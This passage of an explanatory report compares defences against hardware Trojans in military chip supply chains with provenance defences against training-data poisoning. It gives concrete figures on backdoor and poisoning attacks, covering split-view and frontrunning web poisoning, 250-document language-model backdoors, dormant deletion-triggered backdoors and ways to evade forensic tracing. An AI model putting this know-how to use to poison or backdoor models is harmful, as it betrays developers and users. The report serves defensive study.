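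Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the rule depended on a secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule depended on a problem cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance.

The proof covers only backdoors planted through labels, so it excludes attackers who optimise the training inputs themselves, as some clean-label attacks do. Kaneko also cites 2025 work by Christiano and colleagues, who found that some backdoors are impossible to defend against if the attacker can choose the model's function directly.

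The main limitation for a tester is that the proof concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which in practice may come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating a past attack. The proof also assumes that the backdoor works on most triggered inputs. A dormant backdoor does not do so until after the deletion, so Kaneko's result cannot be used to find one at release.

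## What did trusted foundries secure, and what did they leave open?

Tests on a finished chip can miss a hidden function, as can tests on a trained neural network. For its most sensitive chips, the US Department of Defense also tries to control who makes them. Under the Trusted Foundry Program, which began in 2004, it buys certain kinds of chip only from companies whose staff, premises and procedures it has vetted. The vetting is meant to keep hostile people from inserting a Trojan that tests would miss.

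### From one IBM contract to 83 suppliers

The US government once had its own chip factory. National Semiconductor ran it on secured federal land and made parts there only for government use. According to *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (Glum, 2024), the factory closed because it was obsolete and cost too much to run and upgrade without commercial customers.

In 2004 the government began paying IBM instead. One contract gave the government access to an advanced IBM factory in the United States, and another covered security services. The access contract included shared production runs, in which several projects put their designs on one wafer, the disc of silicon that a foundry cuts into chips. A project that needed only a few chips did not have to pay for a full run.

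A foundry handles only one stage in making a chip, so the programme soon widened. Around 2007 the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Defense Department agency in Sacramento, began to accredit and audit other companies, including firms that design, package and test chips. An undated government page on the Trusted Foundry Program gives an early total of 49 accredited suppliers. By 2015 there were 72, of which 22 offered full foundry services, according to testimony cited in the National Academies' workshop record, *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016). The total was 71 in March 2016. *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2022) gives a figure of 80 for September 2022, and *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms* (Chen and Shen) reports that the total had reached 83 by September 2024.

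The programme still depended on IBM for its most advanced chips when IBM announced in late 2014 that it was leaving chip manufacturing. IBM paid another manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, to take over its unprofitable factories. GlobalFoundries had major investors from the United Arab Emirates, and the prospect of foreign ownership voided the security clearances of both plants the programme used. The US committee that reviews foreign investments required a board of approved American citizens to oversee the US business, and GlobalFoundries promised to keep supplying the government until at least 2018.

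DMEA took over the whole programme in 2016. At the 2016 workshop, a speaker from DARPA, the US defence research agency, declared the trusted foundry era over for the most advanced processes. In 2018, GlobalFoundries decided not to develop processes smaller than 12 nanometres (nm), because they would have required billions of dollars in new investment. Manufacturers name their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number usually means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area.

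The programme has nevertheless continued. DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, New York, including its 12 nm process, in 2023, according to Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023). In October 2024 it accredited the chipmaker onsemi's East Fishkill plant, which formerly belonged to IBM, according to Business Wire's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024). DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* page now uses the department's new name, the Department of War, but the purchasing rule is the same.

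### What accreditation checks

DMEA bases trust on "the integrity of the people and processes" that produce a chip. It accredits companies separately for design, for making masks (the stencils that carry a layout onto silicon), for running a foundry, and for packaging and testing. It also accredits brokers and the firms that combine several customers' orders.

An accredited company must maintain a chain of custody, so that someone can account for the design and the parts at every step. It must also prevent deliberate or accidental tampering, stop outsiders from studying the chip to learn what it does, and be a dependable source of supply. The requirements for secrecy and supply have little to do with Trojans. A foreign government could benefit from learning the purpose of a custom chip without altering it, and a chip without a Trojan is still useless if it arrives too late.

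Accreditation does not automatically protect every order a company accepts. Chesebrough advises buyers to explicitly request the controlled procedure, called the "trusted flow", at each stage.

The 2012 rule requiring accredited suppliers covers only chips designed, manufactured or tailored for a specific military use, and the Secretary of Defense's office can grant exceptions. It does not cover off-the-shelf parts, which a participant in the National Academies workshop said made up most of the microelectronics in the department's critical systems. A radar could therefore contain a custom chip from an accredited foundry next to a memory chip that anyone can buy. Workshop participants also heard that more than half of the Air Force's replacement parts came from the grey market, where resellers trade without the manufacturer's authorisation.

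### Trojans that arrive before the foundry does its work

Even a secure, honest foundry will reproduce a Trojan that is already in the design, for example in a licensed block of circuitry. Participants in the 2016 workshop said that owners of such blocks seldom disclosed where the blocks came from or shared the design documents, which the owners regarded as trade secrets. As a result, parts from unknown suppliers were ending up in critical functions such as random number generation, on which encryption depends.

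To reduce this risk, DMEA accredits design firms, and its Trusted Access Program Office offers government projects a library of standard blocks. But a trustworthy design firm can still license a bad block from someone else. A data collector has the same problem with a scraped web page, because it can control how the page is handled only after collecting it.

The department often cannot identify the other suppliers. Glum says that some parts and manufacturing steps are five to twenty tiers below the main contractor, with each tier buying from the one beneath it, and that tracking all the sources can be impossible.

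Insiders are a danger even at an accredited company. Background checks make it less likely that an employee is hostile, but employees still need access to the files, and one hostile person with that access may be enough to insert a Trojan.

### Small orders and old processes

Military orders are usually too small to interest a commercial manufacturer. Sharing wafers helps, but it doesn't pay for a new factory, which cost around $5 billion at the time of the 2016 workshop. A participant there pointed out that government projects used only a limited number of the 72 accredited suppliers.

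When Glum wrote in 2024, the programme could not provide accredited parts below 12 nm, while the most advanced factories were working at 7 nm or less. Most of those factories were in Taiwan and South Korea, and DMEA could accredit only companies owned and operating in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, apart from special arrangements like the one for GlobalFoundries. A military designer who needed the fastest chip available therefore had to buy it outside the programme.

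Glum replies that critics judge the programme too much by its name. Its accredited suppliers cover every stage from design to testing, and its older processes make the parts that the military uses most. Vetting a supplier before production also avoids the need to investigate each part afterwards, which he says could delay a weapons project by years. He accepts that the lack of advanced processes is a gap and proposes to fill it by accrediting new factories in America, and some in allied countries, at several levels of trust. The controls would operate inside ordinary commercial factories, so the government would not need a dedicated one.

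He also warns that moving production to the United States would not be enough, because a factory's location does not show whether its chips are free of tampering. New factories would still need accreditation and audits.

### Zero trust for hardware

In 2015, Kristen Baldwin, a senior engineering official at the Defense Department, told Congress that relying on a single foundry was risky and that the department needed ways to use commercial factories safely. At the workshop the following year, the DARPA speaker argued that technical checks would be cheaper and quicker to introduce than new purchasing rules.

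Later proposals borrowed the idea of "zero trust" from computer networks. On a zero-trust network, a computer gets no special privileges for being inside the building. It must prove its identity for each request, and it gets only the access it needs. NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), a paper from the US defence industry's trade association, applies this to chips. The buyer assumes that an attacker may already be in the supply chain, and accepts a part based on repeated checks, whoever made it.

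This requires a way to measure how much confidence the checks justify, which NDIA calls quantifiable assurance. A buyer might combine a chip's records of origin with factory measurements, electrical tests and a laboratory inspection, then estimate the remaining risk. A risk that is acceptable in a household appliance might be too high in a missile.

NDIA doubts that the idea is ready for use. A network operator can cut off a suspicious computer and reroute traffic, but only one factory may be able to make a particular chip. NDIA also considers several of the necessary tests immature, including those that look for a Trojan in a chip's power use. The costs are unknown, and many current methods put the burden on designers and customers rather than on foundries. Checking a part also does not guarantee that anyone will make it.

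Two of the paper's eleven principal authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which had a commercial interest in keeping accreditation. But their doubts about testing are consistent with the experiments described earlier, in which the best available test patterns failed against longer triggers.

The same authors suggest combining the two approaches by using accreditation as evidence within a zero-trust assessment, so that a chip from an accredited supplier would start with a lower risk score. Chesebrough, whose firm did outreach for DMEA, also presents the approaches as complementary. The trade association NDIA called for a common set of tiered assurance standards in *Clear Demand Signal Needed for CHIPS Success* (2024).

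### Comparing real chips with their designs

One way to verify a foundry's work is to photograph the chip and compare the images with the layout. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four real chips from successive process generations, with about 3.4 million standard cells in total. A red team made ten changes per chip, and a blue team tried to find them.

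Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the red team altered the design files because nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip. This had the same effect on the comparison. When the red team replaced a logic cell in the file with a filler cell, which only takes up space, the chip appeared to have an extra logic cell. Each chip had four of these apparent additions, and the other six changes replaced one kind of logic cell with another.

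The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, then took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope. Software aligned the pictures with the layout and cropped out an image of each cell. To find added cells, it searched for vias, the small vertical connections between a chip's layers, in places where the layout had only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each image with a reference picture of the cell type named in the layout.

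| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. All three misses were replacements on the 28 nm chip. The team also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. Dust or debris caused 161 of them. Although this rate is low, it meant 14 false alarms for every change found. If the 28 nm chip had contained a single altered cell, an analyst might have had to examine about 360 unaltered cells to find it.

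Puschner and colleagues thought that better microscopes and software would probably improve detection. Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images in 2026 and concluded that sharper images alone would not be enough. The red team had chosen its changes at random, whereas a skilled attacker would swap cells that look alike. Dorschel's group found five pairs of cells in the 28 nm library with different functions but identical patterns of vias. Most of these paired an inverter, which swaps 0 and 1, with a buffer, which leaves the signal unchanged.

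They then showed how much damage such a swap could do by replacing two inverters with buffers in the layout of a small processor. The circuit that checks whether a program may use protected memory then always allowed access, so any program could have read the processor's secrets. They did not manufacture the chip. This Trojan has no trigger, so a tester who tried a forbidden operation would notice it at once. Hiding it behind a rare condition would require many more swaps.

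The example also weakens one reason for worrying less about foundries than about designers. Rekhi and colleagues rate a malicious manufacturer as the lesser threat partly because it has to add hardware to the layout, which makes the Trojan easier to detect, but swapping an inverter for a buffer of the same size adds no hardware.

Dorschel and colleagues set the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five matching pairs. This made the 28 nm design only 0.013 per cent larger and raised its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still put one of those cells on the chip, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. The researchers also developed a comparison based on the positions of the vias. It found all 24 of the red team's replacements, but it worked badly on the 65 nm chip, where it raised more than 5,000 false alarms because bright flaws in the pictures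 looked like vias.

Both studies assume the design is clean. A Trojan from a licensed block would appear in both the layout and the chip, so the two would match. The method is also of little use to buyers of off-the-shelf chips, because the manufacturer is unlikely to share the layout.

### Splitting the work between foundries

Another way to use an untrusted foundry is to give it only part of the design. In split manufacturing, an untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted one adds the upper layers. The untrusted foundry sees many gates but not all the connections between them. An employee who wanted to disable the memory check in the last example would first have to work out which gates performed it.

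Speakers at the 2016 workshop suggested split manufacturing as an alternative to the department's existing approach. By 2021, however, NDIA could cite several published attacks that undermined its security. Split manufacturing also does not protect against the designer or the vendor of a licensed block, because both know what the gates are for.

### Recording where chips have been

Since 2025, NIST has been working with industry on better records of where chips come from. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026), written by NIST staff, describes a January 2026 workshop that brought chipmakers together with large customers such as Google, Microsoft and Volkswagen. The participants agreed that no company could solve the problem alone, but few wanted to replace their own tracking systems with a universal one. They were willing to agree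 on shared terms and standards but were reluctant to reveal commercial secrets, and they could not agree on who should pay.

The need for such records is growing because manufacturers increasingly combine several small chips, called chiplets, in one package. A buyer may have to trace half a dozen suppliers for what looks like a single part, so one of the workshop's goals for the following year was a minimum list of facts that every supplier should record. In May 2026 NIST planned to start a prototype within a couple of months, and expected to hold another workshop on its progress in spring 2027.

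NIST's *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) also describes a general method for linking manufacturing records. Each company keeps its own records and connects them to its suppliers' records with cryptographic links that make later changes detectable. A company can prove selected facts about a product without revealing the rest. According to NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*, this lets companies keep their existing standards and protect their trade secrets. Like checksums on a dataset, the links cannot show that a record was false when a supplier entered it, and a chip with an accurate record may still contain a Trojan.

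DARPA's tagging project had a similar limit. It aimed to put a tiny identifying device in a chip's packaging so that buyers could recognise counterfeits. Workshop participants thought this would work as long as the tags went onto legitimate chips. But a chip that already had a Trojan inside when it was tagged would still pass as genuine.

### Has the programme ever stopped a Trojan?

There appears to be no published case of the Trusted Foundry Program finding a hardware Trojan or stopping somebody from inserting one. Glum claims only that in over 15 years no known malicious part had come from an accredited supplier. The programme may have deterred attackers, but it is also possible that nobody tried, or that somebody succeeded unnoticed. Nobody has confirmed a hardware Trojan outside the laboratory from any other supplier either, so this record cannot show whether accredited suppliers are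 safer.

Provenance is a better defence against counterfeits than against Trojans. A Navy engineer at the 2016 workshop presented real examples of cloned and imitation parts that his centre had examined. A buyer can avoid most of these by dealing directly with the original manufacturer, but a genuine part from a well-documented supplier can still contain a Trojan that makes it behave maliciously.

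Provenance would help most after somebody had found a Trojan. Suppose a laboratory discovers extra gates in a chip. If they are also in the original layout, they came from the designer, the design tools or a licensed block. If not, suspicion falls on the people who later handled the files, masks or wafers. Custody records could narrow that group to a few names and identify other chips made from the same masks, so the department would know which equipment to recall. Finding the gates would still require a test or a microscope.

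## What can records of where data came from show about poisoning?

A collector of training data can use provenance to check that nobody has altered a record since a known person supplied it. The collector can also use it to look for poisoned records, either by testing each source's contributions together or by tracing an attack back to the records that caused it. Checking for alterations is more reliable than looking for poison, but it misses records that a contributor poisoned before supplying them.

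### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

Integrity checks usually rely on a cryptographic hash, a stronger kind of checksum. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash whatever the size of the file. Changing a single pixel in a picture gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first.

A digital signature ties the hash to a person. The contributor signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that hash.

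A large dataset has millions of records, so engineers often combine their hashes in a Merkle tree. Suppose a dataset has four records, r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>4</sub>, and H is the hash function. The collector hashes each record to get h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>4</sub>, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes them again:

h<sub>12</sub> = H(h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>)

h<sub>34</sub> = H(h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>4</sub>)

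root = H(h<sub>12</sub>, h<sub>34</sub>)

The collector signs and publishes only the root. If someone later changes r<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>34</sub> and the root also change, so the recalculated root no longer matches the published one. h<sub>12</sub> still matches, which narrows the search to r<sub>3</sub> and r<sub>4</sub>.

The collector can also prove that r<sub>3</sub> was in the dataset without releasing the other records. It hands over r<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>4</sub> and h<sub>12</sub>. An auditor computes h<sub>3</sub>, then h<sub>34</sub>, then the root, and compares it with the published root. The proof needs two hashes for a dataset of four records and 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a million records.

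Now suppose r<sub>2</sub> is a picture of a frog with the checkerboard patch and the label "airplane", signed by its contributor. The signature is valid, the hash matches and the root is correct, because nobody has changed the record since the contributor signed it. The collector can reliably link the picture to the holder of a particular key, but that person may have opened the account that morning.

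### Linking the data to the trained model

In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft adapted a system for authenticating photographs and videos to also cover datasets, training software and models. The creator of a dataset writes and signs a manifest that describes the data and contains their hashes. The manifest or its hash then goes into a ledger that preserves the order of entries, so an attacker who resets a computer's clock cannot make a later version look like the original. However, signing a dataset does not show that a developer trained on it.

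Before training, the developer checks the signatures and recomputes the hashes of the data, the labels and the software. The finished model gets its own manifest, with links to the manifests of the datasets and earlier models used to build it. A buyer could follow these links from a specialised model to the general model it came from, and from there to the training data.

Stokes and colleagues contrast hash comparison with statistical methods of detecting poison, which raise false alarms and miss some attacks. Comparing hashes avoids almost all such errors, but it detects only changes made after a dataset is signed, such as edits by an insider or alterations to the files as they cross a network. It can't reveal that a creator signed a dataset that was already poisoned.

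*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel, describes a system that collects similar records automatically while a model is being made. A program running alongside each stage hashes everything that goes in and comes out. The work runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps other software out and can prove which code it is running. The program signs a record of the stage with a key from that environment and includes the hash of the previous stage's record, so the records form a chain from the model back to the data. They are stored in a public log, built as a Merkle tree, that accepts only additions.

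The researchers tried this on two language-processing models, and it lengthened training by less than 8 per cent. They assessed its security by reasoning and did not stage attacks against it. They also note that graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training, do not yet fully support this kind of proof.

The log in *Atlas* contains "golden values", the hashes of approved files. A golden chip must be free of Trojans to serve as a reference for inspecting other chips, but a golden value only identifies the file that someone approved. If that file contains poisoned records, the developer's copy will contain them too, and its hash will still match.

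A dishonest developer could still publish the hash of one dataset and train on another. *Atlas* guards against this with special hardware. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the private data behind it. The proof shows that a released model came from a particular public model, through a declared training procedure, using data that match a published Merkle commitment. The commitment also covers the data's sources, licences and preprocessing.

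Checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second, but each training step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take two to three and a half days if one machine proved them in sequence. Akgül and colleagues' method applies to fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights, and the approximations it needs make the model slightly worse at predicting text. It would stop a trainer from adding extra records unnoticed. But if the patched frog is already in the committed dataset, the system will produce a valid proof that the model learned from it, just as an honest foundry will build a Trojan that is already in the design it receives.

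### Web pages that change after collection

Web-scale datasets are a good test of these methods because the collector usually knows nothing about the people who control the pages. Of the two attacks described earlier from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, split-view poisoning changes a page after a dataset's maintainer has listed its address, and frontrunning poisoning changes a page just before a snapshot.

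In 2023, $60 a year would have bought an attacker enough domains to control, through split-view poisoning, at least 0.01 per cent of the pictures in each of the ten datasets studied. The researchers tested whether a smaller share would be enough, using their own copy of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent, on domains that were for sale, and left the captions alone. The trained model then misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60 per cent of the time. When the aim was to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable, the attack worked more than 90 per cent of the time. These attacks had no trigger, so they were not backdoors, but a backdoor's poisoned pictures could get into the dataset the same way.

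A stored hash closes this weakness. The maintainer hashes each picture at collection and publishes the hash next to the address, and anyone who downloads the picture later discards it if the hash differs. Hashing the pictures only at release can be too late. COYO-700M, another list of captioned pictures, took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release 0.1 per cent of the pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. A maintainer who first computed the hashes that day could have recorded an attacker's pictures as the originals.

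Checking hashes also rejects a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 download of one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the rest. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match it.

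A hash does not protect against frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the snapshot when the collector computes the hash. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, and the researchers could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when it would copy a given article. About a third of malicious edits last more than an hour before an editor reverses them. From these figures, and without making any edits themselves, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles in a single snapshot, ignoring defences such as blocking the attacker's accounts. For other languages the median was 8.2 per cent, and one reached 25.3 per cent.

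The remedy is to give editors more time to correct malicious edits. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could not time the edits, and the researchers calculate that this would protect 89.5 per cent of articles from a malicious change. Alternatively, it could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Neither approach would help much with a malicious edit that looks reasonable to a human reader.

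Some maintainers acted on the findings. Six of the ten datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the researchers added an option to check them to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they saw. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem.

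The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning. In one dataset they found a single domain whose new owner was serving different pictures, but these were only advertisements.

General web crawls are harder to protect because pages change all the time for legitimate reasons and nobody has a golden copy to compare them with. The researchers suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control more sites.

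### Testing each source's records together

If a signed record can still be malicious, the collector needs a way to judge the contributor. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed one. The method assumes that an attacker can control only some of the sources, such as a few sensors in a large network or a few accounts on a website.

The collector groups the records by a provenance feature, such as the account that uploaded each record or the software version of the device that made it. For each group, it trains one model on all the data and another on everything except that group. If the second model is more accurate on a trusted test set, the collector discards the group. With a million records from 1,000 accounts, this takes about a thousand rounds of training, whereas testing every record separately would take a million. Grouping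 also makes the damage easier to detect, because one poisoned record may have almost no measurable effect.

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on simulated devices. Dishonest devices sent only poisoned records and honest ones sent only clean records, which is the easiest case for a method that judges whole groups. The poison was meant to reduce the model's overall accuracy. The table gives average percentage accuracy with 50 records from each device. The comparison method judges records one at a time.

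| Devices under attack | Only clean records used | No defence | Records tested singly | Records tested by device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.06 | 85.79 | 89.04 | 83.43 |
| 20% | 92.98 | 62.09 | 65.91 | 72.84 |
| 30% | 92.64 | 50.15 | 50.62 | 73.02 |
| 50% | 92.47 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 83.25 |
| 70% | 91.36 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 56.29 |

The models chose between two classes, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Testing by device helped a great deal when the attacker had a fifth of the devices, but did worse than no defence when the attacker had only a tenth. The researchers think the method can wrongly discard a whole group of good records, which does more harm when the groups are large.

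The trusted set also has to be fairly big. In an experiment with 1,000 training records, 200 of them poisoned, the method needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence. With 280, it came close to the accuracy of a model trained only on clean data. In another experiment, which separated handwritten 4s from 0s, the trusted set was usually as large as the training set. A collector with that much trusted data might do better to train the model on it.

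For collectors with no trusted data, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest randomly splitting each group's records between training and testing. To judge a group, the collector leaves it out of both halves, so that a malicious source cannot influence its own test. In a small simulation, removing the poison only from the training half lowered measured accuracy from 82 to 78 per cent, because the test half still contained false labels and some of the better model's correct predictions were counted as errors. Removing it from both halves raised accuracy from 82 to 93 per cent. This simulation is the only evidence in the paper for the version without trusted data.

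A backdoor can escape both versions because it doesn't have to lower accuracy on clean inputs. In the traffic-sign experiments by Gu and colleagues, the network with the flower backdoor did slightly better on clean pictures than the clean network. If all the poisoned pictures had come from one account, leaving that account out would have slightly lowered the network's score on clean pictures, so the collector would have kept the account.

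The network with the yellow-square backdoor scored 0.7 points below the clean one. The rule would drop that account on weak evidence, because an accuracy of 90 per cent measured on 1,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.95 points, and training the same network twice also gives slightly different results. A collector who dropped every account that caused a difference this small would lose many honest contributors.

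In principle, the method works with any measure of performance. Attack success rate would be ideal, but measuring it requires the trigger. A collector could instead run trigger inversion on each pair of models and see whether a suspiciously small trigger disappears in the model trained without one source. That would take a lot of computation and have the same weaknesses as trigger inversion, but it could help with natural triggers. If leaving out the pictures from one airport's camera made the small trigger disappear, the collector would know to inspect those pictures and might find that the trigger was just a harmless logo.

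### How few records an attacker needs

Attackers may need so little data that their share of the training set looks negligible. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do.

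Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the words and word parts that a language model processes). The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

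For the 13-billion-weight models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text, or about one document in every 620,000 if all were the same length. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker who could edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough here.

In other experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German, so a filter that looked only for gibberish would not have caught its training examples. Another made a model comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attacker needed.

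These backdoors might not last until release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted early survive later safety training. The gibberish backdoor is also simple, and more complicated behaviour may take more examples.

Even so, the results make it much harder to spot a bad source by how many documents it supplies, because 250 is an unremarkable number for one website. An attacker could also publish one document on each of 250 sites. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion for later work.

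Testing by source would also be too expensive for a web-scale dataset, because the developer would have to retrain a large language model once for every website. The method is more realistic for fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller and often come from contractors the developer can name. Even then, the developer would have to measure something other than ordinary performance.

### From one triggered input back to the poisoned records

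Once an attack has happened, the developer has a piece of evidence that was missing before release, which is an input containing the trigger. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, use one such input to find the training records responsible. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each training record, estimate how the weights in the network's last layer would move if the network unlearned that record. Poisoned records tend to move the weights in similar ways.
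2. Use these movements to divide the records into two clusters.
3. Make the network approximately unlearn one cluster, then give it the triggered input again. If it is at least as confident in the attacker's label as before, set that cluster aside as innocent. Otherwise, try the other cluster.
4. Divide the remaining records again, and stop when neither new cluster passes the test.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the average loss for the attacker's label was 0.09 (about 91 per cent confidence). The loss was 0.02 (about 98 per cent confidence) after the network unlearned a cluster of clean records, and 6.91 (about 0.1 per cent confidence) after it unlearned a cluster of poisoned ones. The gap was large enough for the procedure to tell the clusters apart easily.

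The researchers tested six kinds of attack, including clean-label ones, on pictures and on software that might be malicious. They measured precision, the share of flagged records that were poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned records that the procedure found. Precision was at least 98.4 per cent and recall at least 96.8 per cent in every case. For the CIFAR-10 backdoor, precision was 99.5 per cent and recall 98.9 per cent. At those rates, if 5,000 of 50,000 pictures were poisoned, the procedure would find about 4,945 of them and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. It took 11 minutes on CIFAR-10 and three and a half hours on 2.6 million pictures of faces.

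Other methods were less dependable. The researchers adapted Neural Cleanse by searching the training set for records that resembled the recovered trigger. This worked nearly as well on the CIFAR-10 backdoor, but it found none of the poisoned records when the trigger was a real pair of glasses, because Neural Cleanse recovered no trigger.

An attacker who knows about the tracing can try to disguise the poisoned records. In one test, the researchers altered these records so that their effect on the weights looked more like that of clean records. This reduced the tracing's precision only to 95.9 per cent, but it also cut the attack success rate from 99.5 to 28.3 per cent.

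Shan and colleagues mostly studied attacks that poisoned a large share of the dataset, including a tenth of the training records in their ordinary backdoor experiments. The same clustering may not isolate 250 poisoned documents among more than a hundred million, and the first step alone would require a calculation for every document.

The developer must also still have the training data. A developer who kept only a list of web addresses may be unable to recover much of it, since only a third of the original pictures in the five-year comparison described above were still available unchanged. Deleting records to satisfy privacy requests also removes evidence.

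The procedure identifies records but not who supplied them. To find the supplier, the developer needs provenance that an attacker could not have forged, which the researchers regard as an open problem. They warn that an attacker might stage an incident to incriminate an innocent supplier, and they want a person to review the findings before anyone takes lasting action. If the provenance is sound, it can serve the same purpose as custody records for a chip with a known Trojan. The developer can stop using the supplier, repair the server where the records entered, and look for other models trained on the same data.

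### What collectors record in practice

Governments now recommend many of these measures. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, voluntary joint guidance for organisations that build or use AI systems. The agencies advise them to choose reliable sources, track where the data came from, use hashes to check data in storage and in transit, and digitally sign approved changes. They also warn about poisoning through web-scale datasets.

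People may not check hashes even when they are published. Two of the ten datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, both collections of faces, already had hashes. The researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify the hashes. For one dataset, the user had to run a separate program to do it.

Records of where data came from are also often poor. Akgül and colleagues cite an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project, that documented problems with licensing and attribution across widely used datasets. If a dataset's compilers did not record a document's source, a later user can hash the document but cannot group it with others from the same source.

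Many developers keep detailed logs of their training runs, including the datasets, settings and results. According to Spoczynski and colleagues, the popular logging tools typically don't authenticate this information. They also had to write their own software to produce signed records for models, because existing tools supported this poorly. An unsigned log is useful for finding honest mistakes, but an insider who can alter the training data may be able to alter the log too.

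## Can provenance controls catch a backdoor that waits for a deletion request?

Provenance controls alone are unlikely to stop a dormant backdoor, because the attacker is a real contributor who supplies authentic records and later makes what looks like an ordinary request to delete some of them. But a developer who knows where each record came from can make the attack harder and retest the model at the right moment. The developer can act when records arrive, before release, when someone requests a deletion, and after carrying it out. Researchers have tested only a few of the possible controls, so much of the case for the others is based on arithmetic and on how the attack works.

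### When the records arrive

A dormant backdoor passes every integrity check. In the attack by Alam and colleagues, a camouflage record is a picture with the attacker's trigger, a little random noise and its correct label. Neither the camouflage records nor the poisoned records change after the contributor signs them, so their signatures and hashes are valid.

The number of records the attacker adds might still reveal the attack. Alam and colleagues added five camouflage records for every poisoned one. If there are p poisoned records for each clean record, the attacker's share of the whole training set is 6p / (1 + 6p). The table applies this formula to the four triggers they tested.

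| Trigger | Poisoned records per 100 clean ones | Camouflage records per 100 clean ones | Attacker's share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 1 | 5 | 5.7% |
| Faint frequency pattern | 2 | 10 | 10.7% |
| Reduced colour depth | 3 | 15 | 15.3% |
| Slight warping | 10 | 50 | 37.5% |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 clean pictures. The patch needs 3,000 extra records and the warping needs 30,000. A company that collects pictures from its users should notice if one user supplies all 30,000, which is more than a third of the total.

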